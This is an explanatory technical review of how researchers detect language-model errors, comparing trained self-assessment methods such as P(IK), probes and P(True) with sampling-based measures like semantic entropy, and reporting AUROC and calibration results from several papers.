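# Trained self-assessment and repeated sampling as ways to tell when a language model does not know the answer

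## What can go wrong when a model answers, and how detectors are scored

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue the text it is given. When it answers a question, a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one. Researchers want to detect wrong answers without already having the right ones. Most of their methods either train some part of the system to signal whether the model knows the answer, or ask the model the same question several times and check whether the answers agree.

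### From question to answer

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. It uses the tokens of the question to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer ends. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities the model gave its tokens, so an answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.72.

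A model assigns these probabilities to strings of tokens, and several strings can mean the same thing. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". A model can split its probability among many phrasings that all name the same city, so a low probability for one sentence need not mean the model is uncertain about the fact.

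How the software picks the next token depends on a setting called temperature. The model first computes a raw score z for each token, and the temperature T controls how those scores become probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at 0.1 the top token's probability rises to about 0.999. At temperature 2 the distribution flattens to 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. Temperature 0 means always choosing the top token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

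Experiments on uncertainty usually need answers generated at both low and higher temperatures. Farquhar and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1 to see how much they varied, and one more at 0.1 as the model's best attempt, which they marked right or wrong. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, marked the greedy answer and compared it with 15 samples at temperature 0.5. Answers agree more readily at lower temperatures, so a claim that a model always gives the same answer should specify the temperature, though Farquhar and colleagues did not find their own method particularly sensitive to the details of sampling.

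The model passes the question through a stack of layers to compute its output probabilities. Each layer produces a long vector of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. Researchers often examine the hidden state at the last token of the question, because it can contain information from the whole question and is computed before the model generates any of its answer.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property off such a vector. The experimenter runs the model on a few hundred or a few thousand questions, stores a hidden state h for each, labels each one, and fits weights w and an offset b so that

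p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

comes out high for one label and low for the other. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues used for comparison, the label was whether the model had answered correctly, and each dataset supplied 400 training examples. That makes it a correctness probe. With "has an answer" and "has no answer" as labels, the same recipe yields an answerability probe. Fitting a probe leaves the model itself unchanged.

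A successful probe shows that the vector contains information about the property, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It does not show whether the model uses that information, or what exactly the information represents. For example, a probe could predict errors quite well just by detecting that a question concerns an obscure topic.

### Four situations

Asked an easy question such as "What is the capital of France?", a competent model answers Paris every time, and only the wording changes. Here, a model "knows" an answer in the practical sense that its sampled answers are mostly correct. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, measure knowledge as the share of answers sampled at temperature 1 that are correct. Random guessing can score well on this measure. They credit Owain Evans with pointing out that a model asked to name a composite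 integer between 1 and 100 would score about 0.75 by picking numbers at random.

The same paper supplies an obscure question: "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" The answer is Idaho, and a Wikipedia article gives it. A model that never picked this up in training will still tend to produce the name of some state, and on another run it may well produce a different one. Farquhar and colleagues call such answers confabulations, meaning that they are wrong and also arbitrary, so that an irrelevant detail like the random seed decides what comes out. When they asked Llama 2 Chat 70B what the protein STARD10 does, the answers included regulating the mTOR pathway, the actin cytoskeleton and meiotic recombination. (It transfers lipids.)

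A model can also be confidently wrong, giving the same wrong answer every time. Asked "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls this an imitative falsehood. People have written it often enough that it is a likely continuation of the question, so a model that imitates human text well will reproduce it. Newer models may well get this question right, but they still make errors that do not vary. Tan and colleagues count an error as self-consistent when the greedy answer and all 15 samples share one wrong meaning. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, from 1 to 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while self-consistent ones held steady or rose slightly. Misconceptions in the training data are one suspected cause, but Tan and colleagues leave the matter open. Another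 cause might be simple association. For example, a model that knows nothing about the rodeo hall might guess Texas every time because Texas and rodeos go together.

The last situation is a false-premise question, such as "How many eyes does the sun have?", an example from *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023). That paper breaks the question into a supporting fact (the sun has eyes) and a request for more information (how many), and defines a false-premise question as one whose supporting fact is false. "Does the sun have eyes?" is not a false-premise question, because it doesn't assume that the sun has eyes and can be correctly answered "no".

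*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collected questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rested on a false presupposition. One was "How exactly is current stored in power plants?", which wrongly assumes that current is stored there. The grid balances supply against demand from moment to moment. The share is probably lower in ordinary chatbot traffic. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) examined 100 real chat questions and found false presuppositions in about 13. The sample is small, but it is a useful corrective to benchmarks made up entirely of trick questions.

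A question can lack an answer for reasons other than a false premise. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) also lists questions whose answer nobody knows, questions of personal opinion, and questions that leave out essential information, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is prescribed per kilogram and the dog's weight is missing.

### Not knowing, and there being nothing to know

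Some questions, like the rodeo question, can be answered with a search engine, and others, like how many eyes the sun has, have no answer. A detector built to catch one kind may be useless for the other, and many papers do not clearly distinguish them.

Some questions have no answer whichever model is asked, while others have an answer that a particular model doesn't know. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the first case data uncertainty and the second model uncertainty. Its benchmark labels unanswerable questions in advance, but identifies model uncertainty only when the model under test fails a question that has an answer. A model that lacks a fact should look it up or hand over to something that can. If the question is missing a detail, the model should ask the user for it, and if the question has a false premise, the model should correct it. Because the model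 can respond with a correction, Yu and colleagues argue that false-premise questions can be answered, though not directly.

The word "abstention" often blurs the difference between a model not knowing the answer and a question being faulty. Kirichenko and colleagues define it as any response that refrains from answering directly, which includes both admitting ignorance and objecting to the question. That definition is reasonable for a study of behaviour, but their unanswerable questions include some whose correct answer has changed since the model's training data ended. Those questions have answers that the model doesn't know. Farquhar and colleagues instead used the version of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, that has no unanswerable questions, so their results are about ignorance and should not be read as evidence on false premises.

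A confidence score that separates correct answers from wrong ones may hardly separate wrong answers from unanswerable questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) sorted one set of questions into those the model answered correctly, those it answered wrongly and those that had no answer, then computed an ordinary confidence score from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For the model Gemma 2 2B, the average score in standardised units was 0.77 for correct answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. Results were similar for four other models of up to 14 billion parameters.

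Ren and colleagues asked 18 models to answer each question, declare it defective, or declare it beyond their own ability. They scored both kinds of declaration with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many cases a model catches with how often its declarations are right. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for defective questions and 29.0 for its own limits, while Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 and 4.0. I would not rely on the exact size of the gap between the two kinds of score, because the unanswerable questions came from a different dataset than the answerable ones and models may recognize them by their style.

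### Ranking and calibration

A detector gives each answer a risk score, and researchers mostly summarise how good the scores are with a number called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Here are five answers with invented scores:

| Question | Model's answer | Correct? | Risk score |
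|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of France? | Paris | yes | 0.10 |
| Of which country is fado the national music? | Portugal | yes | 0.20 |
| When did BSkyB launch its digital service? | 1 October 1998 | yes | 0.50 |
| What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot? | Arthritis | no | 0.40 |
| What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013? | Texas | no | 0.80 |

Two wrong answers and three right ones make six pairs of one wrong and one right answer. The rodeo answer outscores all three right answers. The knuckles answer outscores Paris and Portugal but falls below the BSkyB date. The detector orders five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect detector would reach 1.

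Calibration is how closely a detector's risk estimates match the observed frequency of errors. If a detector puts the risk at 0.3 for each of 100 answers, it is calibrated on those answers if 30 of them turn out wrong, but not if 60 do. The usual summary is expected calibration error, which is computed by sorting predictions into bins, taking the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the observed frequency of errors, and averaging the gaps.

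A detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. The five risk scores in the table average 0.40, which matches the error rate of two wrong answers in five. If every score were halved, the order would not change and AUROC would still be 0.83, but the average score would be 0.20, half the actual error rate. A detector that assigns 0.40 to every answer has the right average but an AUROC of 0.5, so it is useless for deciding which answers to distrust.

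Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model to predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly, then tested its predictions on arithmetic. AUROC was excellent, at 0.928, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, was 0.194, not far below the 0.25 earned by predicting 50% every time. After training on a wider mix of tasks that included arithmetic, AUROC rose modestly to 0.987, while the Brier score fell to 0.042.

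Bad calibration is usually easier to fix than bad ranking. Rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves AUROC unchanged, so a modest set of labelled answers may be enough to correct the level of the scores, but it can't improve the ranking. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) reports both faults in the small model that Apple lets developers run on its devices. The model's stated confidence averaged 98.8% on factual questions, with a calibration error of 70 points and an AUROC of 0.47. The paper treats the AUROC as the more informative figure, because confidence stuck near 99% produces a large calibration error almost automatically.

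AUROC can also mislead because it pools all errors together, so the score depends on the mix of errors. Suppose 90% of a model's errors are like the rodeo example and 10% are misconceptions like the knuckles example. A detector that separates the rodeo kind from correct answers perfectly but ranks the misconceptions at random has an AUROC of 0.95, even though it can't tell a misconception from a correct answer.

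It also ignores how common errors are. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, check the presuppositions behind a set of synthetic questions. The model rejected 93.7% of the false ones and accepted 76.3% of the true ones. If 13% of presuppositions in real use were false, as in their chat sample, then out of 1,000 presuppositions the model would correctly reject about 122 false ones and wrongly reject about 206 true ones.

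### Two families of detector

Trained self-assessment methods learn from questions on which the model's answers have already been marked right or wrong. Some add an output to the model, such as P(IK), which predicts before the model answers how often its answers will be right. Others fit a probe to the hidden states without changing the model, or teach the model to write "I don't know". Once trained, all of these methods take little compute because they need at most one answer per question. However, they require labelled examples, and they depend on new questions resembling the training questions in whatever features the method learned to use.

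Sampling-consistency checks need no labelled examples. The software draws several answers to each question, works out which ones mean the same thing, and treats disagreement as uncertainty. Semantic entropy is the best-known measure of that uncertainty. Drawing and comparing several answers takes more computation than producing one. These checks are designed for questions like the one about the rodeo. They can't flag an answer like the one about knuckles if every sample repeats it. For the question about the sun's eyes, the result depends on whether the model makes up a different number each time, makes up the same one, or objects to the question.

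Experiments can determine whether trained self-assessment or repeated sampling catches more errors, and whether either detects that a question has no answer. It is less obvious how to determine which of them involves self-representation, an internal state that stands for a condition of the system itself and that the system uses as such. In repeated sampling, outside software computes how much the answers disagree, and the model need not receive the result. Farquhar and colleagues remark that language models "just don't know they know what they don't know". In trained self-assessment, the model at least produces the estimate itself. But Kadavath and colleagues concede that their model might be learning how hard a question is in general, and such an estimate would describe the question rather than the model.

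## Training a model to predict whether it knows the answer

Much of the work on trained self-assessment builds on P(IK), or "probability that I know", which is a model's prediction of what fraction of its own sampled answers will be right. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it in 2022.

### How P(IK) training works

Kadavath and colleagues built the training data from the model's own answers. They took questions from TriviaQA, a large public set of trivia questions with reference answers, and sampled 30 answers to each at temperature 1. They put ten solved examples before each question so that the model would answer in the expected format. A program then compared each answer with the reference and marked it right or wrong.

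Suppose 20 of the 30 answers are right. The question then goes into the training set 30 times, with the label "I know" on 20 copies and "I don't know" on the other 10. This is a simple way of teaching the model that the correct output is about two thirds. Training penalises a prediction p with a cross-entropy loss, which over the 30 copies comes to

L(p) = −20 log p − 10 log(1 − p)

With 20 right answers out of 30, the loss is lowest where 20/p = 10/(1 − p), which gives p = 20/30. In general, the best prediction for k right answers out of n is k/n.

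The prediction comes from a value head, a small extra output that produces one number and is separate from the outputs used to choose the next token. The head exists at every token, but Kadavath and colleagues trained it only at the last token of the input, when the model has processed the whole question. They fine-tuned the entire model along with the head.

Training changes the model, so the network that makes the prediction is not quite the one that gave the 30 answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open models in a similar way, using a small set of added weights. With those weights switched on, the network could predict the original model's accuracy but could no longer answer questions itself.

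The training target for P(IK) comes from repeated sampling, with each sampled answer scored for truth. If a model wrongly answers "Texas" to the rodeo question 30 times out of 30, a sampling-consistency check finds no disagreement and reports low uncertainty, but P(IK) training attaches 30 "I don't know" labels to the question. The trained method can therefore, at least in principle, learn about confidently wrong answers. This requires reference answers because, as *Position* (2026) points out, a model can't compute the target without some outside source of truth.

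Researchers still use a similar target. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measures P(IK) as the share of correct answers among 20 samples at temperature 1. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the success rate over 50 samples makes up half of the training target for a model's stated confidence.

That share is an imperfect measure of knowledge. A model that did not know what a composite number was could pick integers at random when asked to name one, and most of its training labels would still be "I know". Any question that is easy to get right by luck has this problem, including every yes-or-no question.

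P(IK) does not penalise a model for giving many different right answers. Asked repeatedly for a composite number, a model that understands the concept perfectly might say 12, then 91, then 50, and its P(IK) should be 1. A method based only on disagreement between answers would classify that model as uncertain. Kadavath and colleagues encountered this problem when they used the spread of sampled answers to predict success on programming problems. The spread became less informative as models grew, because larger models often wrote several different programs that all worked.

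### Familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of P(IK) on trivia alone and another on four tasks. They tested both on those four tasks and on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that neither version had trained on. Each AUROC figure below is the chance that a question the model gets right more than half the time receives a higher P(IK) than one it doesn't. All results are for the largest model, which has 52 billion parameters.

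| Task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on all tasks except GSM8K | Brier score, TriviaQA only | Brier score, all except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a passage) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python (writing a function that passes tests) | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
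| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

P(IK) worked well and was very well calibrated on new trivia questions, but its results on other tasks were uneven. The arithmetic figure is less impressive than it looks, because the problems range from adding two one-digit numbers to multiplying three-digit ones, and the length of the numbers probably indicates much of the difficulty. On LAMBADA, Python and GSM8K, where difficulty is harder to judge from a glance at the question, the version trained on trivia ranked questions only somewhat better than chance.

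Calibration on new tasks was often poor, with scores that were mostly underconfident. The worst case was LAMBADA, where P(IK) was low for almost every passage. The resulting Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. This is not very surprising, because training on trivia can teach the head how often the model fails at trivia but not how often the model can complete a story. Rescaling could correct the level of the scores, but not their weak ranking.

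GSM8K is the fairest test of whether broader training helps on something new. AUROC improved from 0.624 to 0.752, but the model went from mostly underconfident to overconfident, so the extra tasks had not taught it how high to set its scores on unfamiliar material. The Brier scores for GSM8K are not very informative, because the model fails most of the problems and a low P(IK) is nearly always accurate. Across models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters, the larger ones generally applied what they learned from trivia training to other tasks better.

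A much simpler method shows a similar pattern. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) left six open models unchanged and fitted a correctness probe to the hidden state at the end of the question. They averaged the hidden states for questions the model got right and subtracted the average for questions it got wrong. This gave a direction, and they scored each new question by how far its hidden state lay along it. Probes trained only on TriviaQA had an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.83 on trivia and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple arithmetic, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K. As few as 160 labelled questions were enough for robust results, and training on more trivia did not improve results on GSM8K.

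Models do seem to contain the information needed to predict their success on maths problems. Probes that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained on GSM8K predicted success on other GSM8K problems reasonably well, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) also trains probes on maths problems and predicts success before the model has written anything. Probes trained on trivia don't pick up this information, possibly because recalling a fact and completing a chain of calculations fail for different reasons and so have different warning signs.

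### Articles and hints

Kadavath and colleagues trained the head that predicts P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, only on questions without articles. For a question about a rodeo hall of fame, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when they placed the Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in a short article.

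This is evidence against the simplest skeptical explanation, that P(IK) is a fixed rating of how obscure a question is, because the score changed in line with what the model could now answer even though the question stayed the same. Kadavath and colleagues also compared two models with different pretraining and found a small sign that P(IK) is specific to the model. However, the change in score could have been a response to something cruder, such as the mere presence of text on the right topic.

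"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" used GSM8K math problems to test how hints affect P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer. Good hints were worked solutions, cut off at various points. Showing more of the solution generally raised P(IK), most consistently in the version trained on four tasks. Bad hints were solutions that the 52-billion-parameter model had written itself and that ended in a wrong answer. They produced lower scores than good hints but still partly misled the model. Hints from a different problem lowered P(IK).

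So extra text does not raise P(IK) by itself, even when it is mathematical. The results for bad hints are harder to interpret, because a wrong solution should make a right answer less likely but might also lead the model to settle on one particular wrong answer. If P(IK) partly measures how settled the model is, a bad hint could raise it for that reason. The hint experiment can't separate the model's chance of being correct from how settled it is on an answer.

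### Predicting correct answers or consistent ones

Yax and colleagues were able to separate them by using multiple-choice questions. A model assigns a probability to each option, so its accuracy on a question is simply the probability of the correct option, with no need for sampling. They measured consistency from the same probabilities as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model puts 0.97 on a wrong option and 0.01 on each of the other three. Its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is about 0.88. A good predictor of accuracy should give this question a score near zero.

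Before training the models, Yax and colleagues asked them to state their confidence as a written number, which had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation on held-out topics was 0.73. Some of that gain could come from reading confidence from a trained output instead of a written number, but the confidence estimates improved for every model and dataset. This included chat-tuned models, which Kadavath and colleagues had worried might be harder to calibrate.

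Whether the trained models' confidence tracked accuracy or consistency more closely depended on how similar the test questions were to the training questions. Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on some medical subjects and tested it on others. Its confidence correlated 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, even though it was trained to predict accuracy. It greatly overestimated its chances of being right on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems, the correlations were 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When models trained on arithmetic were tested on science or medicine, their confidence again tracked consistency.

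The same trend appeared for individual questions. Yax and colleagues measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was in meaning from the nearest training questions. The greater the distance, the more closely the trained confidence matched consistency. Confidence also began to track consistency early in training, but began to track accuracy only later, and only on questions similar to the training questions.

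This weakens the main theoretical advantage of P(IK) over repeated sampling. Training on marked answers does teach a model about its confidently wrong answers, but apparently only in areas close to the training data. In a new area, the trained score behaves much like an estimate of what a sampling-consistency check would report. It takes less compute than the check but also misses confidently wrong answers. The evidence fits the results with bad hints, but it comes from fairly small models choosing among listed options, so larger models giving free-form answers might behave differently.

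### Stating the confidence in words

Kadavath and colleagues also tried training the model to predict P(IK) without a value head. They asked it, "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and trained it to reply with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They thought this might let a model adapt to a new task from a few examples in the prompt, but early experiments showed no major gains of this kind. They could also read the value head at any token, so they kept using it and left the verbal version for later work.

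*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) returned to this kind of training with models that write out their reasoning before answering. It used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, on maths problems with numerical answers. In one setup, the model stated its confidence before it began to reason, and was rewarded for being close to the share of its attempts at the problem that succeeded. This stated confidence is nearly P(IK) in words. Another setup used the same target but had the model state its confidence after answering.

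Stating the confidence before the answer worked much worse. AUROC was 0.681 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.508 for one with 30 billion, compared with 0.793 and 0.787 when the confidence came after the answer. The larger model gave nearly the same confidence to every problem, so its low calibration error of 0.023 is not evidence that it could tell which problems it would get right.

The training method partly explains the poor result. The reinforcement learning compares several attempts at one problem and reinforces the better ones. The target for confidence before reasoning is the same for every attempt, so if the model also states nearly the same number each time, the rewards hardly differ and the model learns little. Finlay and colleagues avoided this collapse in their own method, which asks for confidence both before and after reasoning, by training only the earlier estimate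 for the first 100 to 400 steps. The poor result therefore does not show that a model has no useful information before it answers, though it has more once it has written a solution.

### Judging a proposed answer: P(True)

To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues sampled an answer, showed it to the model together with the question, and asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). The method needs no fine-tuning, though it works better with solved examples in the prompt.

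P(IK) gives one score to a question, while P(True) can give different scores to two answers to the same question. For example, a model asked for a composite number might answer 91 on one occasion and 97, which is prime, on another. P(IK) estimates how often the model's answers to that question are right, and P(True) estimates how likely it is that a particular answer, such as 97, is right. Kadavath and colleagues therefore describe P(True) as addressing a question about the world and P(IK) as addressing one about the model.

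With twenty solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated. With a fixed, generic prompt, it could still separate right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated, and nearly every sampled arithmetic answer scored above 0.5. Models were also worse at judging their own answers than answers from smaller models. That makes sense, since a model's own mistakes are answers to which it assigned enough probability to generate them.

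Later results for P(True) are mixed. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested it on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. For the model Phi-2, P(True) had a better Brier score than the average likelihood of the answer's tokens (0.210 against 0.269). It also beat likelihood for a DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters (about 0.36 against 0.43), but both scores are worse than always predicting 50%. On questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) had AUROCs of only 0.51 to 0.61 across three models. One of them, a Gemini model, reached 0.812 when it stated its confidence directly, compared with 0.507 for P(True).

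A likely cause of some of these failures is that models tend to agree with whatever answer they are shown. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) corrects for this by also computing P(True) for several alternative answers d₁ to d_K and comparing:

score(a) = exp(P(a)/τ) / [exp(P(a)/τ) + Σ_k exp(P(d_k)/τ)]

Here P(a) is the raw P(True) of the model's answer, and τ controls how sharply the score reacts to differences in P(True). If a model gives its own answer and three alternatives a P(True) of 0.9 each, the answer's score falls to 0.25.

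In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tried a related idea, showing the model more of its own samples. They drew five answers at temperature 1, listed them as "brainstormed ideas", and then asked whether one of them was right. In their example, the question is who was the third president of the United States. The list has Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each, and the model has to say whether Monroe is right. Showing the samples clearly improved P(True) on trivia, arithmetic and LAMBADA, where answers are short. It helped less with programs and worked maths solutions, perhaps because it is harder to see whether two long answers agree.

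The model here receives the disagreement among its samples as text and can take it into account, unlike in an ordinary sampling-consistency check. It can also overrule the majority if it recognises a less frequent answer as the right one. How informative its score is still depends on how one asks for it. In *Also Small Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (2026), models that selected the best of four sampled answers produced some of the most accurate answers, but the score given with the selection was the least informative self-evaluation score in five of six comparisons. In all five, asking the model to judge the selected answer separately gave a better score.

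## Measuring uncertainty by sampling several answers

Semantic entropy scores the disagreement among sampled answers with a formula, so the model never has to judge its own samples. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version, tested on more models, in *Nature* in 2024.

### From ten answers to one number

Entropy measures how spread out probabilities are. Treating every distinct string as a separate outcome when computing it can overstate a model's uncertainty, because differently worded answers can mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues show this with a made-up example. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over strings is still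 0.94, but the model now gives Paris a total probability of 0.9, and the entropy over meanings is only 0.33.

To estimate the entropy over meanings, the software first has the model generate about ten answers to the question, changing only the random seed. It then puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. This check has to include the question because "Paris" alone is not a claim, but as an answer to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

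A second language model judges whether one answer entails another. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that classifies pairs of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 instead. The software compares each answer in turn with the first member of every existing group and starts a new group if none matches.

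Finally, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and divides by the total, so that the group probabilities p_i sum to 1. Semantic entropy is

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Long answers have low probabilities because they contain many tokens. Farquhar and colleagues correct for this by averaging the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens instead of summing them. An answer whose two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.8 then counts as about 0.85 rather than 0.72. They concede that this correction has little theoretical justification.

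Some commercial models do not reveal token probabilities at all. For these, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a discrete version, which sets p_i to the share of samples in each group and so needs only the text. Suppose ten answers to the rodeo question consist of five for Texas, three for Oklahoma and two for Idaho. Then

H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03 nats

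Ten answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0, and ten with all different meanings give ln 10, or about 2.30, the maximum for ten samples. The discrete version performed about as well as the original in the reported experiments.

The calculation doesn't use the fact that Idaho is correct. Five votes for Idaho and two for Texas would give the same 1.03. Semantic entropy is therefore a score for the question, like P(IK), and a user can't tell from it which sampled answer to believe.

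The 2023 formula instead averaged −ln p_i over the groups without giving larger groups more weight. It would give 1.17 for the same three shares, so entropy values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

### Voting on answers and checking claims

In self-consistency, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, the model works through a problem several times and the software returns the most common final answer. For the rodeo samples above, that would be Texas. *Comparing Uncertainty Measurement and Mitigation Methods for Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues, 2025) also lists self-consistency as a way of calibrating a model, since the most common answer's share of the samples can serve as a confidence score.

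That share does not depend on how the remaining votes divide. If five samples are "Texas" and the other five are five different states, the winner's share is still 0.5, but semantic entropy rises from 1.03 to 1.50. "Texas" is not obviously less likely to be correct in the second case, so finding out which score works better requires experiments.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) flags doubtful claims in longer texts. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and the software checks whether the others support the claims in the first. According to *BEACON* (2026), which proposes a rival detector, the comparison can use shared words, the similarity of the words' vector representations, or the probability that one text contradicts another.

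Farquhar and colleagues adapted semantic entropy to the same task. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage, and extracted 150 factual claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, a language model wrote six questions that the claim might answer. They used questions rather than resampling each sentence because a new sentence might discuss the person's family where the original discussed their profession. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and they computed the entropy of those answers together with the original claim, then averaged over the six questions.

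This method detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, and better than a version of P(True). However, when each detector rejected the most suspicious 20% of claims, those remaining were slightly more accurate with P(True). Farquhar and colleagues attribute most of the method's errors to badly targeted questions.

Refusals also needed their own rule, because several answers of "unknown" match one another and so would have low entropy. The software set uncertainty to its maximum when more than half of the answers contained a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available".

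### How well it predicts errors

The main experiment in *Nature* used six models: Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. All of them date from 2023. Each model answered 400 test questions from each of five collections, covering trivia, Wikipedia facts, life sciences, Google searches and simple maths problems. GPT-4 marked the answers against reference answers. These are the average AUROCs over the 30 combinations of model and collection:

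| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples and sampled answers in the prompt | 0.698 |
| Entropy over strings | 0.691 |
| Correctness probe | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy averaged between 0.78 and 0.81 across the model families and sizes, compared with 0.691 for entropy over strings. Both methods start from the same samples, so most of the improvement comes from grouping answers by meaning.

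The probe did even worse when it was trained on one collection of questions and tested on another. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also found weak transfer from trivia to maths. But this probe was simple and had only 400 labelled questions per collection to learn from, so other trained methods could score higher than 0.687.

Simply counting the distinct meanings among the sampled answers works nearly as well as semantic entropy on some questions. With OPT, an older model with 30 billion parameters, Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 distinct meanings among ten samples when the model got a trivia question wrong and 1.89 when it got it right. The count had an AUROC of 0.79 on trivia, compared with 0.83 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on questions about a supplied passage, where the count scored 0.66 and semantic entropy scored 0.77.

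Results on newer models are more mixed. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) tested Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, released in 2024. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 on trivia, 0.737 on life sciences and 0.688 on medical questions, compared with 0.813, 0.669 and 0.642 for a correctness probe. On the medical questions, the plain likelihood of the answer did as well as semantic entropy, at 0.690. These figures are uncertain by roughly 3 to 6 points, so sampling was clearly better than the alternatives only on trivia.

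*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) tested the same Llama model and the January 2025 version of Mistral Small 24B. The AUROCs below are for discrete semantic entropy with five samples.

| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Likelihood of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Google searches | 0.732 | 0.615 | 0.627 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Maths problems | 0.860 | 0.414 | 0.647 |
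| Llama 3.2 3B | Wikipedia facts | 0.707 | 0.555 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Trivia | 0.775 | 0.710 | 0.614 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Google searches | 0.762 | 0.731 | 0.695 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Maths problems | 0.866 | 0.843 | 0.645 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Wikipedia facts | 0.719 | 0.687 | 0.698 |
| Mistral Small 24B | Trivia | 0.688 | 0.647 | 0.672 |

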